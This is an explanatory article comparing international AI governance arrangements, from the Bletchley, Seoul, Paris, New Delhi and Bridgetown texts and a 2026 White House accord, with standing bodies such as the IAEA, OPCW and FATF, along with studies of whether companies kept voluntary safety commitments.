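# International AI governance: standing bodies, funding and enforceable red lines compared with declarations

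## What makes an international promise binding, staffed and enforceable

International AI governance is the set of agreements and organisations through which governments try to jointly manage a technology that most of them do not control. Since 2023 it has mostly produced declarations, which governments or companies sign but which create no legal duty. Some scholars, officials and company leaders want a more durable arrangement, with a permanent organisation that has staff, dues and inspectors, and rules that carry consequences for breaking them. Governments faced this choice long before AI, and most of the evidence about it comes from other fields, such as nuclear material, weapons, the ozone layer and money laundering.

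In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in England. The declaration created no office and gave nobody the job of finding out what each government did next. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, by contrast, has inspectors who return every year to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In 2025 its staff made nearly 3,000 checks in the field across 191 states, verified more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA reported a similar number for 2024, with more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

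### The vocabulary

According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often call an agreement a declaration to show that they are stating aspirations and do not mean to bind themselves. The guide's example is the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. But whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended, not on its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China, for instance, is a binding treaty. Parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gained legal force later as customary law, meaning rules that states have come to accept through long practice.

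A *treaty* is a written agreement that is legally binding on the states that ratify it. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. *Ratification* is a state's formal consent to be bound. It usually comes some time after signature, so that the government can win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998 but never ratified it, so it was never bound by its target. A treaty also has to *enter into force*, which commonly happens once a fixed number of states have ratified it. A 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations had still not entered into force when the UN published its guide in 1999.

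Negotiators who cannot agree on details sometimes start with a *framework convention*, which contains general duties and a way of taking decisions, and add specific obligations in a later *protocol*. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was followed by the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits particular chemicals.

A *standing body* is a permanent organisation with staff, a budget and regular meetings, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose member states adopted its programme and budget for 2026–2027 (OPCW, 2025). A body's *mandate* is the list of things it may or must do. The IAEA's mandate, set out in its statute, includes running safeguards so that nuclear material under its supervision does not serve any military purpose. A *red line* is a use, behaviour or capability that an agreement forbids outright, whatever the benefits,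 as the Biological Weapons Convention forbids germ weapons.

*Verification* means that an outsider checks whether a party is keeping its promise. For example, an IAEA inspector examines the seal on a nuclear container instead of relying on the operator's word. *Enforcement* means consequences that make breaking a rule worse for a party than keeping it. If a member of the World Trade Organization loses a dispute and does not comply with the ruling, the winner may get permission to raise tariffs against it.

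Verification and enforcement are separate tasks, as Iran's case shows. The IAEA stopped all its field checks there in February 2026 because of the military conflict, its director general told the agency's board in June (*Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, 2026). By then inspectors had made one routine visit, to the Bushehr power plant. For 2025, the agency could reach no conclusion about nuclear material at several Iranian facilities, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) treated this as a question of Iran's compliance. The agency could report what it had been unable to verify, but getting Iran to grant access was up to other states.

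### Four properties that vary independently

An international arrangement can have any one of legal force, permanence, funding and penalties without the others, so real arrangements do not fall on a single scale from declarations to inspections.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Permanence | Money | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | None | No body of its own | None of its own | None |
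| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Binding | A support unit with a handful of staff | Dues by country, plus voluntary gifts | None of its own; a state may complain to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Binding | An agency with inspectors, the OPCW | Budget that member states adopt | Loss of rights in the agency; referral to the UN |
| IAEA safeguards | Binding, by agreement with each state | An agency since 1957 | Dues and voluntary gifts | Report to the UN Security Council |
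| Financial Action Task Force (1989) | None | Open-ended mandate, secretariat in Paris | Dues | Public lists, which members back through their own laws |

The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but has almost no staff. Its members pay assessed shares of its costs, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists by country on its *Latest Information* page. UNODA also reports that the convention's support unit has had to seek outside money to help African states implement the treaty. CBW Events, a chronicle of chemical and biological arms control, acknowledges that the convention has no institutional structure or formal verification, and adds that biological weapons did not spread in the way many commentators feared.

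### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. By contrast with the previous case, it has no treaty behind it and no legal force, yet governments take it seriously. According to the legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020*, it began as a very short paragraph in the economic declaration of the G7 summit in Paris in July 1989. It was formally temporary for thirty years, until ministers made it open-ended in the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), where they also wrote that they did not intend the document to create any legal rights or obligations.

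Instead of law, the FATF relies on its members' commitments to follow common standards and undergo peer reviews, which it publishes. It had 38 members in 2019, including the United States, China and the European Commission. Its plenary meets at least three times a year and decides by consensus. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) provides the secretariat, and each member country pays an equal base fee plus a share based on the OECD's scale.

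The FATF puts countries with serious gaps in their controls on one of two public lists. The "grey list" is for those that have promised to fix the gaps by agreed dates, and the "blacklist" is for high-risk cases. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reported that on 30 October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco off the grey list after visits to each, and kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the blacklist. The FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. The lists don't bind banks directly, but American law requires American banks to assess country risk, and the lists inform that assessment.

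Researchers disagree about how much the lists achieve and how they work. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argued that when a credible assessor flags a country, banks and investors may restrict its access to capital, which gives its government a reason to comply. Listing does seem to reduce capital inflows. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found a large and statistically significant fall. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, written for the Inter-American Development Bank, tried to separate the effect of listing from adjustments that firms make while a review is still under way, and put the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP.

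In a conference draft, *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) doubted, however, that market pressure explains the FATF's influence. Both findings could be right, since a listed country may lose capital without that loss being the reason its parliament rewrites the law. The safer reading is that the lists have a cost, but nobody has yet shown that this cost is what makes governments act.

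The arrangement also has a legitimacy problem. The U4 Anti-Corruption Helpdesk's *The FATF process and low and middle income countries* describes criticism that higher-income states still drive the agenda, and calls for more openness in the listing process. The criticism arises because 38 members adopt the standards, while the FATF and nine regional bodies assess nearly every country against them.

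### Why AI raises the question across borders

A few companies in the United States and China build the *frontier models*, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, but these models affect people everywhere. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that people in Nairobi can be using a language model from Silicon Valley within seconds of its release. Narrower systems also cross borders. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer-detection algorithms that misdiagnose patients in the Global South because their training data, which came from high-income countries, contained no darker skin tones or different disease profiles. The patients' governments have little power over the developers.

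Huang infers that no single state can regulate AI effectively, because developers drift towards the weakest jurisdiction and multinational companies face conflicting rules. This seems too strong. The United States and China can each regulate their own developers, and a state that controls a chokepoint in the chip supply chain can use export controls to affect developers abroad. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *International AI Institutions* (2023) lists export controls as an option alongside treaties and new organisations. Huang's claim fits other governments better. They can set conditions on what enters their markets, but Huang concedes that the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious attempt, has not yet had the hoped-for influence abroad. The claim also fits the two leading states when they deal with each other, since each will be slow to restrain its own companies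 if it expects the other not to.

### Seven kinds of institution

The same literature review sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models by function. It is still a useful overview, though it only covers proposals up to 2023.

*Scientific consensus-building* bodies, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), establish what is known and leave the response to governments. Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI of this kind. Roberts objected that almost two decades of multilateral assessments came before the IPCC, and that AI has no such groundwork. *Political consensus-building and norm-setting* bodies, such as the G7 or the yearly conferences of a climate treaty's members, bring states closer to a common position. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International AI Organisation, based in a neutral country, that would start with non-binding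 standards. The usual worry is that a broad membership will agree only on the weakest terms every member accepts.

The FATF and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) both fall under *coordination of policy and regulation*. Huang notes that ICAO's standards won near-universal adoption without sanctions, and a state that departs from one only has to give notice. For AI, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. Members would put trade barriers on uncertified countries and on products with uncertified AI in their supply chains. As with the FATF, the penalty would come from the members' own markets. Because each state would inspect its own companies, fewer industrial secrets would cross borders.

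Calls for "an IAEA for AI" belong under *enforcement of standards or restrictions*. Altman and colleagues, then leading OpenAI, proposed an international authority for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Stewart objected that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material. Others objected that an AI agency that developed as slowly as the IAEA would be overseeing models several generations out of date. The IAEA dates from 1957, its first safeguards document from 1961, the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968 and the Additional Protocol, which widened its powers of verification, from 1997.

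*Stabilisation and emergency response* bodies watch for shocks and coordinate the response, as the Financial Stability Board does among central banks and finance ministries. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, which could also block uploads of highly dangerous open models. A body that responds after a model is released may be too late.

*International joint research* pools money and talent, as the particle physics laboratory CERN does. Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium would go further by running the world's only advanced AI facility, under a global moratorium on any other system trained with more than a set amount of *compute*, or processing power. The moratorium is a red line, so someone would have to check that others complied. *Distribution of benefits and access*, the last model, covers bodies like the vaccine alliance Gavi. Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI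 Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI for countries that lack it, which might persuade them to join a wider regime but could also spread dangerous technology.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. Under its statute, the IAEA promotes the exchange of nuclear science and the training of experts as well as policing nuclear material, and the reviewers thought AI might need a similar hybrid. They found most of the 49 proposals vague about the attributes such a body would need. They left open whether it should decide by consensus or by majority, and whether an informal club would be enough at first.

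## What AI declarations and voluntary commitments have delivered since 2023

In the three years since November 2023, governments and the leading AI companies have produced at least eight prominent texts on advanced AI, none of which is a treaty. Only a few contain a specific promise with a date, so that outsiders can later check whether the signatory kept it.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration promised to identify the risks of frontier AI together, build national policies in proportion to those risks, and meet again. The United States, China and India all signed (Business Standard, 2026). The declaration set no deadlines apart from plans for further summits in South Korea and France. Its most lasting product was a shared review of the evidence, which governments at the summit backed. Experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua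 Bengio published it in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain and the United States also announced national institutes to test advanced models, but the declaration probably deserves little credit for them, since the British prime minister had announced the British one some days before the summit opened.

The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 had a more concrete result, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed and four more joined later. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. If the company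 could not do so, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. No other text from these three years contains such a demanding promise. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no office was responsible for judging the results.

The Paris summit of February 2025 shifted the focus from safety to adoption of AI. In its commentary *France's AI Action Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed to the change of name from "safety" summit to "action" summit. France and India co-chaired it, and people from more than 100 countries took part, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories called for AI that is open, ethical, safe and sustainable, but set no deadline. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders counted 62 signatories,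 32 more than at Bletchley, and warned that the text stopped short of concrete measures.

China supported the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain declined to sign, DW (2025) reported. Their objections were nearly opposite. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation would deter innovation. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address the harder questions about national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

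The United States rejoined the signatories at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration. Its seven principles cover subjects such as skills, access, trustworthy systems and energy efficiency. Its most practical element is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that Business Standard described as voluntary and non-binding. The declaration contains no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times. The computer scientist Stuart Russell still welcomed it, saying it mattered most that governments were making commitments. In the same week the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any form of global governance for AI. The summit also drew more than $250 billion in investment commitments for AI infrastructure.

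The number of endorsements tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the declarations' safety content shrank. This can be read as outreach, since many more governments now take part, but it also suggests that getting more signatures required weaker safety content.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord is a national agreement, but it matters for international governance because these companies build most of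 the leading models outside China.

The signatories agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

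House Speaker Mike Johnson called the accord "a statement of principles" and its commitments voluntary, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported that Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies assessing only their own. Trump's and Musk's descriptions don't quite fit the text, because the companies will meet to agree on standards but nothing in the accord's four layers has one company inspecting another.

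The outside auditor is the most valuable of the layers but also the least defined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or single method of testing, so two companies could each pass an audit and the results might not be comparable. The auditors report their findings to the company's own board, and the four layers include no duty to publish them. The accord also has gaps in coverage. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and neither did Jeff Bezos of Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

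The administration did follow up. On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That puts the report at about the beginning of February 2027. On 3 December officials from the task force met the six companies and set dates, which the accord itself had lacked:

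- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for its internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, an independent board committee meets to review compliance.

Even here, the commitments vary in strength. In the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "agreed" to hire auditors and "committed" to the minimum standards, but they only "will aim" to have the board committees meet. As of early December none of the dates had passed. Still, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) could report specific deadlines about nine weeks after the signing, and journalists will be able to check the first by asking each company for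 the name of its auditor.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty participants, some by video. They included the leaders of eight other countries, the American treasury secretary, Bengio, and executives of seven AI companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call, in which both governments and frontier developers made promises.

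Some clauses promise an action and others only express an opinion, so the table follows the wording of the English text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Subject | What signatories commit or agree to do | What they only recognise, acknowledge or might explore |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a public repository | The role that the existing network of national AI institutes can play |
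| Developers' conduct | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; build in ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | The need for continuous risk management and real-time monitoring; the danger when people strip the safeguards out of a model |
| Outside testing | Support independent evaluators where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | |
| Liability | | The need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
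| Incidents | Share information, report and give early warning, in general terms | The value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure and confidential channels | |

The clause that would matter most for a standing institution is the weakest. In it, the signatories recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help and what its scope could be, but they do not plan one. ABC Color, summarising the French presidency's account, reported that the signatories would study the creation of such a mechanism and that policy makers had committed to clarifying liability. Both claims are stronger than the English text, so anyone who reads only the press coverage will overestimate what governments promised.

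Some of the firmer clauses also depend on things outside the declaration. All signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Where a country has no standards for frontier models, this adds nothing. The clause on outside testing has a second qualification, that support for evaluators must be consistent with existing practices. A developer that already lets outsiders test its models on its own terms could therefore argue that it need not change anything. The shutdown clause is better because it covers internal use as well as public release, and because a company either has a shutdown mechanism or does not.

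The declaration sets no dates and creates no office. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French communiqué also lacked a timetable and a system of sanctions. The closest thing to a next step is the plan by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, to put AI at the front of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

The number of signatories depends on the date of the count. The Dutch government's page lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reports that Canada's announcement listed six states, four civil society groups and ten companies, the tenth being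 Sakana AI of Japan. Canada said the text was open to new signatories and the list would change. By 20 November the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 17 states and 10 developers, and on 23 November Macron cited 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The figures are compatible if about nine governments and one or two companies joined in the two weeks after the signing.

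Neither the United States nor China appears on either of the early lists. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies on the Dutch list that had also signed the White House accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had signed the accord but were missing from the Paris list of 9 November, while Microsoft was on that list but had not signed the accord. Companies can choose the text that suits them, and the two contain different promises. The accord includes auditors and, since December, deadlines, while the Paris text includes publication and whistleblower protection.

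### The Bridgetown Call to Action

Two weeks later the United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It was not meant to produce a negotiated text, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, organisers expected Chinese experts to attend, and military uses were off the agenda.

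The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. He wanted them to develop it within a year and establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Gill had earlier described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions.

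This is a weaker instrument than the Paris Declaration. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the hosts' text as a political appeal without firm financial pledges, found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, and considered it unclear who would formally join. The secretary-general has asked governments to meet the one-year target, but they have not accepted it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it.

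The summit did have wide interest behind it. Gill said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September, up from three in 2017, and that 32 states and the European Commission had signed a separate Norwegian and Finnish call for the control of frontier models. Smaller countries may gain more in practice from having teams that respond to computer security incidents, because a framework for testing and reporting would be of little use to a government with nobody to receive the reports. Gill cited a World Bank report that found 500 such teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries.

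### Whether signatories kept their word

The Seoul commitments allow the best test because companies agreed to publish a safety framework by a set date. By late 2025, many months after that date, twelve of the twenty companies had done so, including most of those at the frontier. The commitments had a visible effect, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before the Seoul summit and would presumably have kept them without it.

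In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos of the French non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve published company frameworks. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have reached only 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks set a quantitative limit on acceptable risk or a capability level at which development would pause, although the Seoul promise centred on thresholds and a possible halt.

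These scores are lower than a strict reading of the Seoul text would give, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, whose standards the companies never promised to meet. The study also assessed documents, so a company with careful practices but thin documentation would score badly. SaferAI campaigns for stronger risk management and was among the civil society signatories of the Paris Declaration. These caveats do less to explain the study's finding that pause thresholds were missing.

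Jennifer Wang and colleagues found similar results for an earlier set of promises, which companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over 50 percent, and OpenAI came first with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may protect their weights but have reasons not to describe their security in public. That secrecy weakens the commitment as well as the study, because a company has little to lose by breaking a promise that outsiders cannot check.

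No body has been able to hear or rule on disputes over whether a company has kept its voluntary commitments. In 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of safety tests at the time. Google maintained that it was honouring its public commitments.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, which had been the strictest part of its own policy since 2023. The company argued that a pause by one developer would do little good if its competitors carried on. That may be correct, and it is an argument for a rule that covers everyone. The promise was also easy to withdraw, since the company only had to revise its own document and announce the change. It needed nobody's consent and faced no penalty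 beyond criticism.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back the planned release of its Astra 6.1 model because internal tests had found that it did not meet safety standards, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The Seoul commitments were meant to encourage this kind of restraint, but outsiders cannot tell whether they influenced the decision, since a company also has commercial and legal reasons not to release a faulty model.

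Researchers have studied older summit promises for much longer. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects commitments from each G7 summit, scores every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure, and converts the results to percentages. The G7 average is about 75 percent, and the G20 average, which a sister project calculates in the same way, is slightly lower. This is better than cynics would expect of documents without legal force, but less impressive than it sounds, because a country that only partly kept every promise would still score 50 percent.

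High compliance may also mean that the promises were easy. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states tend to sign treaties requiring what they already intend to do, so a good compliance record can coexist with very little change in behaviour. The argument fits the AI texts well. The first companies to publish frameworks already had them, and most frameworks are vague about the commitment that would have required a company to stop.

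### The argument for soft law

Lawyers use the term *soft law* for norms that guide behaviour without binding anyone. In the classic defence, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that states often choose soft law for good reasons. It is easier to negotiate, requires them to give up less sovereignty, and lets them learn about a problem before they commit to fixed rules. Soft law is attractive for AI because the technology changes within months and no government is sure which rules will still make sense in three years.

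The record since 2023 supports the claim that voluntary commitments can be agreed quickly. Several leading developers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed the ten voluntary Dumfries House Principles in early December 2026. The principles took two months to negotiate after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Few treaties have opened for signature in two months, let alone entered into force.

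Another advantage of declarations is that rival states will sign them. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, while no binding instrument on frontier AI has both countries' signatures. However, the American delegation could sign the New Delhi declaration and reject global governance in the same week because signing did not require it to accept anything it opposed.

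The third claim is that declarations settle a vocabulary. Later texts build on earlier ones. The Paris Declaration cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork, and terms such as "frontier model" and "loss of control" now appear in documents from many governments. But the agreement on words is not secure. On the day of the White House accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" wherever legally possible with "super intelligence", a term that already had a narrower meaning.

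The most important claim is that soft law can prepare the way for binding law, and older cases offer evidence for and against it. The trade in hazardous chemicals is a good example of success. In the 1980s companies in rich countries could export pesticides that their own governments had banned. In 1989 two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the Environment Programme, introduced a voluntary procedure. Each participating government received information about listed chemicals and recorded whether it would accept imports, and exporting countries were supposed to respect the answer. In 1992 governments called for a binding version by 2000. They adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, and it entered into force in 2004. In the fifteen years before then, the voluntary procedure partly served the same purpose, and officials learned how to run it.

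By contrast, non-binding commitments on forests have not led to a global treaty. At the Rio conference in 1992, governments adopted the Forest Principles, which were explicitly not legally binding. Several industrialised countries wanted a convention, but Malaysia, India and others saw one as a threat to their sovereignty over their resources. A series of UN panels and forums followed, and in 2007 the General Assembly adopted another non-binding instrument. Talks on a European forest treaty ended without agreement in 2013. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack warned in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that states can use non-binding instruments to resist binding ones as well as to prepare for them, and the later history of the Forest Principles looks rather like resistance.

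The two cases seem to differ in the kind of promise made. The chemicals procedure, run by two agencies, involved repeated acts that could be observed, since it was clear whether a government had refused a chemical and whether a shipment had left. The Forest Principles were general and obscured a disagreement about who should pay for conservation. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and the stakes in pesticide exports were much lower than they are in AI.

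On this reading, Bletchley and New Delhi resemble the Forest Principles, while Seoul comes closer to the chemicals procedure because each company had to produce a document by a deadline. In September 2025 California turned part of the Seoul promise into law, obliging large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for violations. The law does not prohibit a company from developing a model whose risks it cannot contain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the binding AI Act, also requires a framework. It goes further than California's law by having developers proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but the developer still makes that judgement first.

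## Why a permanent body might do better than a declaration

When British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, nobody had the job of deciding who was right. Supporters of a permanent international body think it would do better because its staff would check promises, keep track of them and build on them all year round. Political scientists have developed this argument since the 1980s, mostly for trade and arms control. They argue that a permanent body can gather information that no single state has, keep expertise between summits, make each new agreement easier to reach and notice cheating sooner.

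### What states gain from a permanent staff

Governments can cooperate through summits, phone calls and one-off treaties without setting up organisations. In *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) explain states' use of organisations by two properties, centralisation and independence. Centralisation means that states do their joint work through one stable organisation with its own administration. Independence means that its staff can act with some autonomy, and often neutrality, within defined areas. An office that books rooms and circulates papers for a summit provides centralisation but has almost no independence.

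Independence matters most among governments that distrust each other. If American officials reported that a Chinese company had broken an AI agreement, few people in Beijing would believe them, and Washington would doubt a Chinese report too. A report by a mixed staff who answer to both governments is more likely to be believed. Abbott and Snidal also described a use of independence they called laundering, in which a state acts through an organisation because the same act would look worse coming from the state itself. A government in debt may accept conditions from the International Monetary Fund that it would resent from the US Treasury. But independence is always limited, because member states write the mandate, fund the body and can leave.

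Governments now learn about frontier models mostly from the companies that build them. *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, a World Economic Forum essay by Katy Knight, who runs an American foundation, argues that governments and funders place large bets based on information from the actors they are trying to govern. A permanent body that received confidential reports from several countries could spot a pattern that each government would miss, such as the same failure in models from different companies.

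But permanence alone does not produce good information. The World Health Organization is a large permanent body, and its members report every year on their own readiness for outbreaks. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* describes these self-assessments as open to manipulation. The organisation introduced outside evaluations to address this, but they are voluntary and their use remains limited. Its staff could do better work if members gave them the right to check. In *Trust but Verify*, Abbott (1993) argued that states choose such powers to suit the problem, and complained that many theorists had neglected the rules by which agreements produce information.

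Each host of the AI summits has set its own agenda, so the focus shifted from "safety" to "action" in Paris. A permanent staff would carry work over from one meeting to the next. Knight wants governments to share failed experiments as they happen instead of waiting for yearly meetings. She proposed judging the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI by whether it created lasting mechanisms.

A former chief of staff of the OECD made a similar case in IPS Journal in October 2026, after the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." In response, she proposed deciding what an international AI body must do and then giving it the expertise and budget to do it. Her model was the technical body behind the OECD's convention against bribery. That body assesses each country, and members approve its report by consensus minus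 one, so no single government can block it.

She also pointed out that an international staff would have few national counterparts to work with, at least at first. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision, works because its members send officials with roughly the same job. Few countries have an AI ministry, and she wrote that none of these ministries can investigate or punish companies.

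A permanent body can make new agreements easier to negotiate. Ten states that negotiate in pairs need 45 separate agreements. As *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats* points out, each country repeats the same complicated process with every partner. A permanent forum replaces this with one negotiation, with voting rules and drafting staff already in place. The tobacco convention, for instance, has a governing body and a permanent secretariat. In 2012 the governing body adopted a protocol against illicit trade in tobacco, which entered into force in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

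The same article warns that negotiations can fail or produce an unworkable treaty, and that states pay the costs early and benefit later. A permanent body saves money only if its members expect to make several agreements. AI probably meets this condition, since any technical rule will need revision within a few years. But six years from adoption to entry into force would be far too slow, so an AI body would need a way to update its rules without ratification each time.

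### Why governments often choose something looser

Governments sometimes prefer informal groups to permanent bodies, which suggests that permanent bodies are not always better. Vabulas and Snidal (2011) argued in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* that states prefer groups such as the G7, which meet regularly without a formal organisation, when they need speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Governments also sometimes bypass established organisations and create something new. E-International Relations lists several such cases, including the Financial Action Task Force, which governments founded in 1989 even though the International Monetary Fund and the OECD already existed.

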